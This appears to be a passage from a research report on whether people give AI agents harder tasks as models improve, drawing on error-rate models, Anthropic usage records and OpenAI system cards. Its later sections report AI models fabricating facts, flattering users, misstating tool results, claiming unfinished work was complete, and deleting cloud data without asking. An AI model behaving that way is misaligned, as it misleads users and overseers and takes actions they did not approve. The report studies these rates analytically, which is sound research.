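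METR fits a different curve, which Zhao writes as 1/(1 + (*d*/*h*)^β). When failure has no downside, a user on this curve chooses an error rate of *a*/β, so a user with *a* = 0.1 and β = 1 fails 10% of the time. But if *a* and β are both 1, there is no best task length, because the chance of success falls so slowly on very long tasks that the user would always do better with a longer one. Nobody chooses ever-longer tasks like this, which suggests that failing at a month-long project does have a downside.

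The illustration also assumes that each task is a single unit. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. If a user can cut a large job into pieces and check each one before starting the next, a better model won't necessarily lead to longer pieces or more failures per piece.

### What makes the error rate rise or fall

Small changes to the payoffs break the scaling. The table below gives the error rates that users would choose under the half-life model if success earned an amount proportional to the task's length. In every row, a failed one-hour task loses as much as a successful one earns.

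| Situation | 1-hour horizon | 10-hour horizon | 100-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of failure proportional to length | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| The same, but no task takes over an hour | 27% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Cost of failure proportional to the square of length | 30% | 13% | 5% |
| Cost of failure the same at every length | 26% | 61% | 63% |

A limited supply of hard tasks has the largest effect. With a ten-hour horizon, the user in the second row would like to delegate tasks of four and a half hours but has none that long, so the rest of the improvement makes the agent more reliable. This is the same ceiling as in Trammell's model. An accountant whose longest job for the agent is a one-hour reconciliation would be in this position however good the agent became.

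Errors also fall when the harm from failure grows faster than the value of success. A bad change to one file is easy to reverse, but an agent that spends a week restructuring a company's database can break things that other people have since built on. In the third row, the user still chooses longer tasks as the model improves, from about half an hour to two hours to nearly seven. Claim 1 holds here but Claim 2 does not, because the tasks lengthen much more slowly than the horizon.

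The error rate rises if every failure carries the same fixed penalty. For example, a user might have to apologize to the client after any failure, and the apology might do the same harm whether the task took ten minutes or ten days. That harm is large compared with the possible gain on a short task, so the user is careful, but it hardly matters on a long one. Mathematically, the fixed penalty plays the same part as *k* in Trammell's model, and the chance of success falls toward the same limit of 1/e. If a failure also carries a penalty that grows in proportion to the task, the error rate still rises but levels off at a lower value. When the total penalty equals the value of the task plus one hour's work, the error rate goes from about 10% to 26% to 27% as the horizon grows from one hour to 100.

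Real tasks probably combine these features. A programmer may face a fixed loss from every failure, a further loss that rises steeply once the work affects customers, and a shortage of projects that last longer than a month. The error rate could then rise at first and fall later.

In all these cases, the choice of task depends on the cost of failure to the person choosing. Suppose a failure costs a company nine times what a success earns, but the employee who delegated the task bears only a ninth of that cost. The employee will choose tasks that succeed 73% of the time, when the company would want 95%. Neither rate depends on the horizon, so a better model would not narrow the gap.

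### The hardest task and the average task

So far, the user has picked one length of task. Most people have tasks of many lengths and can delegate every one that seems worth the risk. If a failure does four times as much harm as a success does good, delegating is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 80%. In the half-life model, that is true of every task up to about a third of the horizon.

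The hardest task such a user delegates has a 20% chance of failing, whatever the model. The average error rate is lower and depends on how task lengths are distributed. If tasks are spread evenly over length, with as many between 50 and 60 minutes as between zero and ten, the average is about 10.4%. It stays there as the horizon grows, because the user adds enough longer tasks to cancel the improvement on the shorter ones.

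Short tasks may be much more common than that. Suppose instead that the user's task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that equal numbers of tasks take one to ten minutes, ten to 100 minutes, and 100 to 1,000 minutes.

| Horizon | Longest task delegated | Error rate on that task | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 minutes | 10 minutes | 20% | 8.2% |
| 5.2 hours | 100 minutes | 20% | 4.5% |
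| 52 hours | 1,000 minutes | 20% | 3.1% |

The average error rate falls even though the user's standard has not changed. If the user had kept to tasks of one to ten minutes, the improvement from the first row to the second would have cut the error rate from 8.2% to 0.9%. It fell only to 4.5%, so the change in tasks offset 50% of the expected reduction. If tasks were spread evenly over length, the same rule would produce an offset of 100%.

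The number of failures stays nearly constant, although someone who saw only the average might conclude that the user had become more cautious. If there are 100 tasks in each tenfold range of lengths, the user sees about eight failures in the first row and nine in each of the others. Nearly all of them come from the longest tasks, which by the last row take a human up to two working days.

Rising capability can push the hardest task a person delegates toward the edge of reliability while most of that person's tasks become safer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers give agents increasingly complex tasks and that the agents succeed more often. A strictly constant error rate would not fit that pattern, but a constant standard for the hardest task could explain it.

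### When rivals spend the improvement

Competition gives people another reason to take more risk. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive version of a model in which companies race to build a powerful technology. Each company chooses a combination of safety and performance. Accepting more risk lets it build a more capable system, which helps it beat its rivals as long as no disaster happens.

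A safety breakthrough makes a system safer at any given level of performance. But it also lets each company increase performance while keeping the old risk of disaster, and a company that holds back may lose to one that doesn't. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Trager, explains that these performance increases can completely erode the breakthrough's safety benefit.

The erosion stops at what the group calls a performance boundary, where more performance becomes too expensive. A company at the boundary can't trade a safety improvement for more performance, so risk falls. In one of the group's examples, total safety stays the same until the companies have improved safety enough to reach the boundary, and then it rises. Safety research may therefore help most when companies care little about safety, because those companies are already at the boundary. This odd conclusion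 matches the exchange about restraint.

In the model, a safety improvement can also raise the total risk. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because it requires two restrictive assumptions. The improvement must work at every level of performance, and a particular mathematical rule must decide who wins the race. The group also admits that its model leaves out one way compensation could continue at the boundary. Safer methods may help researchers invent more capable systems, which would move the boundary outward.

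Two law firms that use the same AI agent could be in a similar position. If clients choose whichever firm promises the larger job by Friday, longer tasks become more valuable to both. In the earlier illustration, where failure carries no penalty, this would mean a higher *a*, and each firm would accept more failures than it would without a rival. If clients can easily see mistakes and leave because of them, competition would instead raise the penalty for failure, and each firm would accept fewer failures. Trager's result depends on rewards for performance being stronger than penalties for risk.

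Some experimental evidence supports the assumption that rivalry changes behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's last choice, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Their general willingness to take risks did not fully explain these choices. However, the experiment used a simplified race, and a company with lawyers and customers may behave differently from the participants.

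### What the mathematics leaves open

Only measurement can show whether the success curve keeps its shape as models improve. Ord notes that METR's original estimates had the 50% horizon doubling every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213, which is what a uniform stretch would produce. He adds in a later article that κ has changed little from one model to the next. But few measurements exist near 99%, the success rate a user would want if failures did serious harm, and Ord calls the horizons there deeply uncertain.

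*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two. If so, users would have reason to move straight to 30-minute tasks and stay there for a while, and their error rate would fall as AI improves.

To predict a user's error rate, one would also need facts about the payoffs: how the value of success and the loss from failure change with the size of the task, and who bears the loss. The competitive models depend on comparable facts about technology. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies developers that divide their spending between safety and performance. Whether more expensive computing power makes those developers safer depends on whether performance or safety responds more strongly to extra computing power.

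Finding enough longer tasks may be the hardest condition to meet. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's updated estimates, reports that horizons had been growing about tenfold a year and predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027. If tenfold growth continued, a user who now delegates one-hour tasks would need ten-hour tasks next year and 100-hour tasks the year after to keep the error rate constant. Horizons may grow more slowly for people's own work than for benchmark tasks, as Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI and Google. Slower growth would give users more time to find longer tasks but would not remove the need for them.

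## What usage records show about task difficulty and success

Records of real use can show whether people give AI harder tasks as it improves, and whether those tasks fail more often. None of the main studies follows individual users through several model releases, and nearly all come from Anthropic. To protect privacy, the company's researchers generally have Claude read users' transcripts instead of reading them themselves. Claude answers fixed questions about each transcript, such as how long the task would have taken a person, and the researchers study the totals. Most estimates of difficulty and success are therefore Claude's.

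| Records | Dates | Measure of difficulty | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 400,000 Claude Code sessions | October 2025 to April 2026 | Price of similar freelance work | Claude's verdict, with or without hard evidence |
| 1 million Claude chats in each sample | November 2025 and February 2026 | Schooling, human working time, wages | Claude's verdict |
| 200,000 Claude Code transcripts from Anthropic staff | February and August 2025 | Claude's rating from 1 to 5 | None reported |
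| Claude Code sessions of Anthropic staff | August to December 2025 | Four levels, chosen by Claude | Claude's verdict |

### Coding sessions

The largest study of coding is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers sessions from about 235,000 people. To judge how substantial each session was, Anthropic used real job postings to estimate what the work would cost on a freelance marketplace. By this estimate, the average session was worth 27% more in April 2026 than in October 2025.

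The kinds of work people did with Claude Code also changed. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Operating software, which includes deploying and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%, while writing documents and analysing data rose from about 10% to 20%. This shift can't explain the whole rise in value, because value also rose within each of the main kinds of work, by 43% for building software, 34% for operating it and 32% for fixing it.

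Fixing may have fallen because programmers moved on to bigger projects, as Claim 1 predicts. The decline may also partly reflect better reliability on the old tasks, since some fixes are to code that Claude wrote earlier, and a model that makes fewer mistakes leaves less to fix.

Anthropic measured success in two ways. For *judged success*, Claude read the whole transcript and decided whether the person had achieved their goal. *Verified success* also required at least one piece of hard evidence, such as a passing set of tests, a saved code change that matched the request, or the user's explicit confirmation. Anthropic left out the 7.7% of sessions that had no clear goal.

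The two standards put the error rate for the same sessions at about 70% and about 8%. Among users with at least an intermediate grasp of the task, 28–33% of sessions were verified successes, while 91–92% succeeded at least partly. The higher error rate includes many sessions in which the work may have been fine but left no proof, such as when a user copied out a script and ran it elsewhere.

In sessions that produced code, the verified success rate over the seven months was 34% for people in software jobs and 29% for everyone else. Anthropic reports that both rates rose during that time but doesn't give the size of the increases in the main text. If more valuable sessions were also more difficult, users took on harder work and still failed less often, which supports Claim 1 and counts against Claim 2.

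This inference has some gaps. Success rose among sessions that produced code, whereas the 27% rise in value is across all sessions. Verified success could also have risen because Claude Code ran tests or saved changes more often, which would leave more evidence of success even if the work was no better. And the study doesn't show that the same people changed their habits. It averages fewer than two sessions per person, and Anthropic reports elsewhere that Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026.

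Users may also have become more skilled. Anthropic had Claude rate how well each user understood the task, then compared sessions from the same month that had similar value and involved the same kind of work. Novices reached verified success 15% of the time, about half the rate of users with at least an intermediate understanding. A novice who learns the subject over seven months could therefore succeed more often even if the model never changed.

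Anthropic also found that, among sessions that ran into trouble, the estimated value roughly doubled from the least to the most expert users. It suggests that novices get stuck on routine problems and experts on challenging ones. If so, counting their failures equally would hide a large difference in difficulty.

### Newcomers and experienced users in chat

In Claude's chat product, the average task became slightly simpler between November 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic estimated that the schooling needed to understand a user's prompts fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years. The time a person would need to do the task alone fell by about two minutes, or roughly 1% of the November average of 3.1 hours. Over the company's series of reports, the average wage for the kind of work people brought to it has also fallen, from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour.

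Much of this came from changes in who was using Claude and where. New sign-ups brought more casual users, who asked about sports, products and home maintenance, and personal use rose from 35% to 42% of chats. Coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because many students were on winter break. Programmers also kept moving their work from chat to Claude Code, which took some demanding tasks out of the chat records.

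A shift in the mix of tasks can change the error rate even if the model stays the same. In the November sample, Anthropic estimated a success rate of 78% for help with personal life and 61% for software development. At those rates, the overall error rate would drop by 1.7 percentage points if a tenth of all chats switched from software to personal life.

The average also combines new and experienced users, who bring different tasks. Anthropic compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. The experienced group's prompts required about 6% more schooling to understand, and a larger share of their chats were about work. Their typical requests included AI research, revising manuscripts and raising money for a startup, while newer users were more likely to ask for haikus, sports scores and party food.

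Experienced users also succeeded more often, by about 5 percentage points. When Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, the gap shrank to about 3 points. After it also accounted for the model, the purpose of the chat and the user's country, the gap was about 4 points.

Experienced users' lead over newer users fell from 5 points to 3 when the two groups were compared on the same tasks. This suggests that experienced users' mix of tasks was slightly easier for Claude, even though their prompts were more sophisticated. If they had chosen tasks that Claude was more likely to fail, the same comparison should have widened their lead. They may still have brought harder versions of each task.

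Anthropic thinks people may learn to use Claude better with practice, but it gives two other explanations for the gap. One is survivorship bias, since people who got poor results may have left before the study. Suppose 100 people sign up. Half succeed on 60% of their tasks and half on 75%, so the average is 67.5%. If 40 people from the less successful half leave within six months, the average among those who remain is 72.5%. The experienced group would then have a 5-point advantage over a similar group of new users, although nobody had improved or changed tasks.

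The other explanation is *self-selection*. Early users may have been different from the start, for instance because more of them were programmers. Their tasks in February might be much the same as those on their first day. Only histories of individual users, like those Hicke and Tomlinson had for Bing Copilot, could separate these explanations from real migration.

### Matching the task to the model

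Users' choices between models also provide evidence on whether they save harder tasks for stronger models. Anthropic offers Opus, a more capable and more expensive class of model, alongside cheaper ones. Paying chat users used Opus for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones. For every extra $10 in the hourly wage associated with a task, Opus's share rose by 1.5 percentage points in chat and 2.8 points through the API.

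This is fairly good evidence that some users match models to tasks, but the effect is modest. In chat, a task associated with a wage $40 higher is only about 6 percentage points more likely to go to Opus. Many people may stay with the default model. Others may avoid Opus because it uses up their allowance faster, or because a cheaper model does the job well.

Matching makes it hard to calculate an offset from usage records. Doctors give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, so those patients may die more often even when the drugs work. Similarly, a stronger model could have a lower success rate than a weaker one because it gets harder tasks. Comparing the models' success rates would then understate how much a user gains by switching to the stronger model for the same task.

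### The cost of harder tasks

The January 2026 report gives some idea of how many extra failures migration to harder tasks causes, because it compares success on easy and difficult tasks in the same week of November 2025. In chat, Anthropic found 70% success on tasks requiring less than a high-school education and 66% on tasks at college level. Through the API, success fell from about 60% on tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% on tasks of five hours or more.

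These slopes are gentle, and the API line crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. Under Ord's original half-life model, an agent with that horizon would succeed on about 91% of half-hour tasks and 37% of five-hour tasks. Claude did much worse than that on short tasks and somewhat better on long ones. Short requests can fail for reasons other than length, such as missing information, and customers may try only the long tasks that look promising.

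In chat, the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, and Anthropic had to extrapolate its trend line to tasks of about 19 hours to reach 50%. For comparison, it cites METR time horizons of about two hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released just after the data were collected.

Time horizons from usage records differ from those from METR's tests for several reasons. Users choose their own tasks, considering how much work it would take to explain a problem to Claude and how much time they would save if it succeeded. A chat user can also break a long job into steps and correct each one. Anthropic relies on Claude's estimates of how long tasks would take a human, and random errors in those estimates tend to flatten the curve of success against task length. Anthropic also plotted averages for whole categories of work, so a single point can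 combine quick jobs and week-long projects.

Taken at face value, the slopes suggest that users who move to harder tasks lose little reliability. With the same model, a customer who moved from tasks of under an hour to tasks of over five hours would see about 15 more failures per 100 tasks. A chat user whose prompts went from school level to college level would see about four more. Across Claude's users, the schooling needed to understand prompts rises by almost a year with each year since sign-up. If individuals changed at that pace, harder prompts would add about one failure per 100 tasks each year, which even a modest improvement in the model would more than offset.

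But those slopes describe tasks that people chose to bring. An employee whose manager demands longer jobs would have to delegate some they would otherwise have kept, and their failures could rise faster. Anthropic's comparisons between places don't show how much faster. Across countries, success was lower where prompts were more sophisticated, perhaps because better-educated people attempt harder tasks. Across US states, success was higher where prompts were more sophisticated, but this relationship became statistically insignificant once Anthropic accounted for other differences.

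### Anthropic's own engineers

Anthropic's staff are closer to a stable group of users, although its workforce also changes. In *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analysed internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025. Claude's average rating of task complexity rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. Fixing an error in loading Python modules is typical of the lower figure, and building a caching system, which stores data for faster access, of the higher one.

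The staff also asked for different work. The share of transcripts involving new features rose from 14% to 37%, and the share involving design or planning rose from 1% to 10%. In an average transcript, Claude's longest run of actions without human input was 21, up from about 10 in February, and the number of human messages fell by a third.

In interviews, engineers described starting with simple tasks and handing over more complex ones as they gained trust. One compared this to using Google Maps first for unfamiliar routes and eventually for the daily commute. Several called the limit of what they would delegate a "moving target" that shifted as models improved. These interviews are the most direct account of task migration in Anthropic's studies, but the engineers work for the company that makes the product and did not answer anonymously.

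Not all the new work was harder. Employees estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. Some of this work was ambitious, such as scaling up projects, but it also included documentation, dashboards and small repairs that people had never found time for. Engineers preferred to delegate work that was easy to check or low-stakes. If a better model leads someone to delegate ten more easy chores, their observed error rate falls, which partly offsets the effect of any harder tasks they add.

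The data on success come from a later period. Anthropic sorted internal sessions into four levels of complexity and found that the success rate at the highest level doubled between August and December 2025. Unlike an overall success rate, this comparison holds difficulty roughly constant, although tasks within the top level may also have become harder. Over the same months, human interventions per session fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3.

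Even if Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubles, people may then attempt more of them, which could offset much of the drop in its overall error rate. Suppose Claude initially succeeds on 30% of the hardest tasks and 90% of the rest, and the hardest tasks make up a fifth of the total. Its overall error rate is 22%. If success on the hardest tasks doubles to 60%, the error rate falls to 16% with the same mix of tasks, but returns to 22% if the hardest tasks grow to two-fifths of the total. Anthropic's staff changed their mix of tasks by about that much between February and August, when the share of transcripts involving new features more than doubled.

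### Longer runs and looser control

Anthropic found that the median Claude Code turn, measured from when Claude starts working until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds and varied only between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. One might expect turns to have grown longer if users had been giving Claude Code much harder jobs.

The change was in the longest runs. At the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, duration rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that new users may have changed the mix of runs, or that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

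Turn length is a poor measure of difficulty, since a faster model can do a bigger job in the same 45 seconds. The difference between the median and the longest turns fits the example in which a user's hardest task moved toward the edge of reliability while most of their tasks became safer. But a small group of ambitious users could produce the same pattern, and turn lengths alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

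Experienced users also handed over more control. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those with about 750 sessions. Yet the more experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Harder tasks or a change in how people supervise could explain some of the extra interruptions. Experiments in which researchers plant errors are a better test of whether people are checking less.

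The product influences how much people delegate. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) compared work in Claude Code with work in chat and Cowork, an agent for office tasks. A typical chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds, while a typical Claude Code session produced one from a single prompt. Opus handled 54% of Claude Code sessions and only 10% of the others, but Claude Code users gave Claude more independence even in sessions that used the same model. An increase in delegation after a new release could therefore come from people switching products.

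### Developers who would not give AI up

METR (2026) accidentally found evidence of changing task choices while trying to measure how much AI speeds up experienced open-source developers. In an experiment that began in August 2025, 57 developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. The design depended on developers listing their ordinary work.

Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR that they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. Some left tasks unfinished when METR had forbidden AI for them, and one finished none of those tasks. METR concluded that its estimate of the speed-up from AI was unreliable, since the missing tasks were probably those where AI helped most. METR also paid developers less than in its previous study,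 which may have added to the problem.

The finding, which comes from outside the AI companies, supports the idea that people with access to AI take on different work. But the developers were not necessarily moving toward the edge of reliability. Some told METR that they now chose types of task that suited AI's strengths. A job that would take a person 20 hours may be easy for an AI that reliably finishes it in two. If developers filled their week with such jobs, their tasks would get longer while their error rate fell.

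### How far to trust Claude's verdicts

Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot observe what happens after a session ends. Claude may record a session as a success even if the user throws the code away the next day, or if a legal summary contains an error that nobody notices until a hearing. A user's silence is weak evidence of success, because Potts and Sudhof often found failed conversations with no overt sign of trouble. Counting errors that reach the public gives a separate check.

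Anthropic has tested parts of the method. In its coding study, automatic logs showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that Claude labelled as creating or modifying code. This supports Claude's labels for the type of work but does not establish that the code was correct. For the chat measures, Anthropic compared Claude's answers with a researcher's on a small set of transcripts. It says it is confident in the direction of its measures but warns against treating any of them as exact.

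Checks on other model-graded measures have been small too. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a model estimated how long work would have taken without AI, and METR had only 34 known answers to test it against. The transcripts came from seven members of METR's technical staff over one month.

The wording of a question can also produce false reports of failure. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however minor, so they need to let it answer that nothing went wrong. Anthropic's success measure lets Claude choose success, but the line between partial and full success still depends on judgment.

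Changing the model that classifies the data could also alter the results. Anthropic classified its November 2025 sample with a newer model than it used for the previous report, and notes that such changes usually have modest effects. The coding study avoids this problem by using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge all its sessions, including those from October and April.

Even a consistent grader can be misleading if mistakes are harder to spot in harder work. Suppose 20% of tasks fail both before and after an upgrade, but users move from easy tasks to hard ones. If the grader misses a fifth of the failures on easy tasks and half of those on hard tasks, the recorded error rate falls from 16% to 10%. The move to harder tasks would have offset the whole improvement, yet the model would look more reliable in use. This is the most serious weakness in using Claude's verdicts to reject Claim 2, because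 the bias grows as users move to harder tasks, which is the change the claim describes.

### Price is a poor measure of difficulty

The evidence that tasks became harder is also indirect, because the coding study measures their value. Freelance prices reflect how long the work takes people, how scarce their skills are and what clients can afford, none of which directly measures how likely a model is to fail. A routine program may be expensive because few people know the language it is written in. A seating plan may be cheap to commission but involve constraints that a model gets wrong.

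Wages have the same weakness. In the June 2026 report, pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about one-twentieth as much computation. Computation is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, but the example shows that a higher wage doesn't always mean more work for the model. Each wage figure also covers a whole occupation, so it is the same whether a pharmacist asks about one common drug or about a patient taking twelve.

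Estimates of value may depend on success, because Anthropic compares what happened in each session with freelance jobs. If a better model finishes a whole feature where its predecessor finished half, the later transcript may look more valuable even though the user made the same request. Part of the 27% increase could then come from better performance on old tasks. Estimating value from the user's opening request alone would reduce this problem.

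A task's value also doesn't measure how much damage a mistake could do. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a Stanford University project which found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning tasks that affect other people or are difficult to undo, in over half of their Claude conversations. That is more than earlier research had suggested, but the data cover only April and May 2026, so they can't show whether the share is rising. In a separate sample of actions that agents took through the API, Anthropic judged only 0.8% irreversible.

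### What the records imply about offset

Coding success rates rose between October 2025 and April 2026, so harder tasks most likely offset less than 100% of the improvement in AI capability. The rise could also mean that Claude missed a growing share of failures. OpenAI similarly reports that its own researchers give agents more complex tasks and see more of them succeed. This evidence also comes from a company studying its own staff and products.

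Nobody can calculate the offset from the published results. Suppose the success rate in coding sessions rose by four percentage points. If April's models would have raised it by five points on October's tasks, the offset was 20%, but if they would have raised it by ten points, it was 60%. If sessions became more valuable but easier for the model, the offset could be negative. Anthropic could measure it by rerunning October's requests on April's models, as Potts and Sudhof did with older chats.

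The chat records are less informative, because Anthropic reports how experienced and newer users differed in a single week, not how the same people's success changed over time. The offset for the average chat user is plausibly near zero, since the average task hardly changed. But that average could hide a large offset among people who have used Claude for a year, as in the worked example with newcomers.

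METR is analysing data that could narrow the range. Anthropic gave it summaries of about 250,000 Claude Code conversations from April and May 2026, choosing that period because it included the release of a new model. Preliminary results suggest that newer models save users more time. Users probably change their habits little in the first days after a release, so comparing success just before and just after it would roughly measure the improvement on the old task mix. A second comparison several months later, preferably with the same users, would show how much of that improvement remained.

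## Whether errors reaching the world have become rarer

When Claude grades its own sessions, it misses errors that people discover after the session ends. Journalists, programmers, judges and AI companies count AI errors from outside the conversation, and some have repeated their counts. Some of these repeated counts measure the fixed-task error rate, and others measure the observed error rate. If Claim 2 is right, the fixed-task rate should fall while the observed rate stays level.

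### False claims in ChatGPT

For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company gave older and newer models prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations, then had a grading model check their answers against the web. OpenAI charted these results:

| Change of model | False claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5's fast model | 12.9% → 9.6% | 20.6% → 11.6% | 6.8 → 5.9 |
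| o3 to GPT-5's reasoning model | 12.7% → 4.5% | 22.0% → 4.8% | 7.7 → 7.2 |

Human checkers agreed with the grader on 75% of claims, and OpenAI found that the grader tended to catch more errors than the humans did. The GPT-5 models made about 15% fewer claims per answer, which left fewer chances for a mistake, but the share of their claims that were false also fell. Progress then slowed, and OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) rated GPT-5.2's reasoning model on par with or slightly better than its predecessors.

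For later models, OpenAI reported results on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. In its announcement of GPT-5.4, quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up*, the company said that the model's claims were 33% less likely to be false and its answers 18% less likely to contain an error. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a 23% improvement in the accuracy of individual claims but only 3% fewer answers with an error, because GPT-5.5 makes more claims per answer.

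If an answer makes ten claims, each with an independent 4% chance of being false, it has about a 34% chance of containing an error. If the error rate per claim drops to 3% but answers grow to 13 claims, that chance is still 33%. The added length cancels nearly all the improvement for someone who needs the whole answer to be right, even though users haven't asked for anything harder.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports slightly fewer factual errors for GPT-5.6 than for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI (2026) reports substantially fewer for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. These comparisons use conversations that users flagged for older models' mistakes, and OpenAI warns that error rates on them are much higher than in ordinary use. They may also exaggerate the improvement, because they leave out questions that only a newer model gets wrong.

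All these comparisons hold the task mix fixed, so they measure how much the models improved, which is the denominator of the offset formula, but not how often ChatGPT users now receive a false claim.

### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI has also measured sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and deception in live traffic. On fixed prompts, GPT-5's fast model scored 64% lower for sycophancy than GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, where some users got the new model and others kept the old one, sycophantic answers were 69% rarer among free users and 75% rarer among paying users. Deceptive answers, such as false reports of what a tool returned, fell from 7.7% of live traffic with GPT-5.1 to 1.6% with GPT-5.2.

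These falls are evidence against a full offset, but users in an early test have had little time to learn what the new model can do. A later shift in the tasks they choose could matter a great deal. On a set of impossible coding tasks, GPT-5.2 was deceptive more often than GPT-5.1 (25.6% compared with 17.6%), so users who moved from chat to difficult coding might not have seen the same improvement.

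*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, compares fixed prompts with live use more directly. They took ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2, removed GPT-5.2's last answer and had GPT-5.4 write a new one. After GPT-5.4's release, they graded its live answers the same way as the new ones. The table gives some of their results per 100,000 answers.

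| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's prompts | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Claiming unfinished work was complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |

At face value, the offset for fabricated facts is 139%, because the replayed conversations suggested that GPT-5.4 would halve their rate and they instead became more common. But Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rewrite answers from its own live conversations. The model and prompts were the same as in live use, so any difference had to come from the simulation. This simulation error explained most of the largest forecasting errors. Without it, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

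An important change in prompts is still possible within a factor of 2.5. The measure treats doubling and halving alike, so it can't show whether the new prompts made failures more likely. The category also covers only claims that the model's own reasoning indicates are untrue, not honest mistakes. OpenAI later noted that its grader for fabricated facts has lower precision.

Misstated tool results rose threefold, almost exactly as the replay predicted. GPT-5.4 also misstated them more often on the old conversations, so harder requests aren't needed to explain the rise.

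The live sample came from the second and third weeks after release. It left out file attachments, ChatGPT Enterprise and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, where one might expect much of the harder work. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes users' adaptation to new abilities as a major concern with the method.

The same method could measure the offset properly if researchers ran three combinations through one simulator: the old model on old prompts, the new model on old prompts, and the new model on prompts from several months after its release. The simulator's errors would then largely cancel when the results were compared. OpenAI already compares one simulation with another in its GPT-5.6 report for this reason, but to forecast a new model's effect rather than to measure changes in use.

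In the same report, OpenAI replayed its employees' coding-agent sessions and found that GPT-5.6 Sol took actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than an earlier model did. Monitoring of live internal sessions showed an increase of similar size. Harder requests can't explain the increase in the replay, because both models started from the same sessions. In a similar replay, the next model, GPT-6 Astra, had about 53% fewer serious flags than Sol.

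### Answers about the news

In February 2025 the BBC reported significant problems in 51% of AI assistants' answers to questions about its news. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, followed this with a larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), in which journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, gives 37% as the figure comparable to the BBC's 51%.

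The broadcasters ran the tests, so users could not respond to better assistants by asking harder questions. But the news changed between the two rounds, and some stories are easier to summarise than others. The fall in errors is therefore reasonable evidence that the assistants improved, but it comes from only two rounds and doesn't show whether the questions people ask on their own changed.

The lower error rate also doesn't mean that people receive fewer bad answers. At these rates, people who asked just 38% more questions would receive as many flawed answers as before. The EBU cites a survey in which 7% of online news consumers, and 15% of those under 25, used AI assistants for news, so usage has plenty of room to grow. The number of bad answers also depends on which assistant people use. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant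 in the study.

### Code changes from AI agents

On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, AI agents can submit pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers accept or reject. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) tracked the share of these requests accepted each week. The share rose from about 60% to 80% for an agent called Devin and stayed level for Codex and GitHub Copilot. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that acceptance rates fluctuated without a steady trend.

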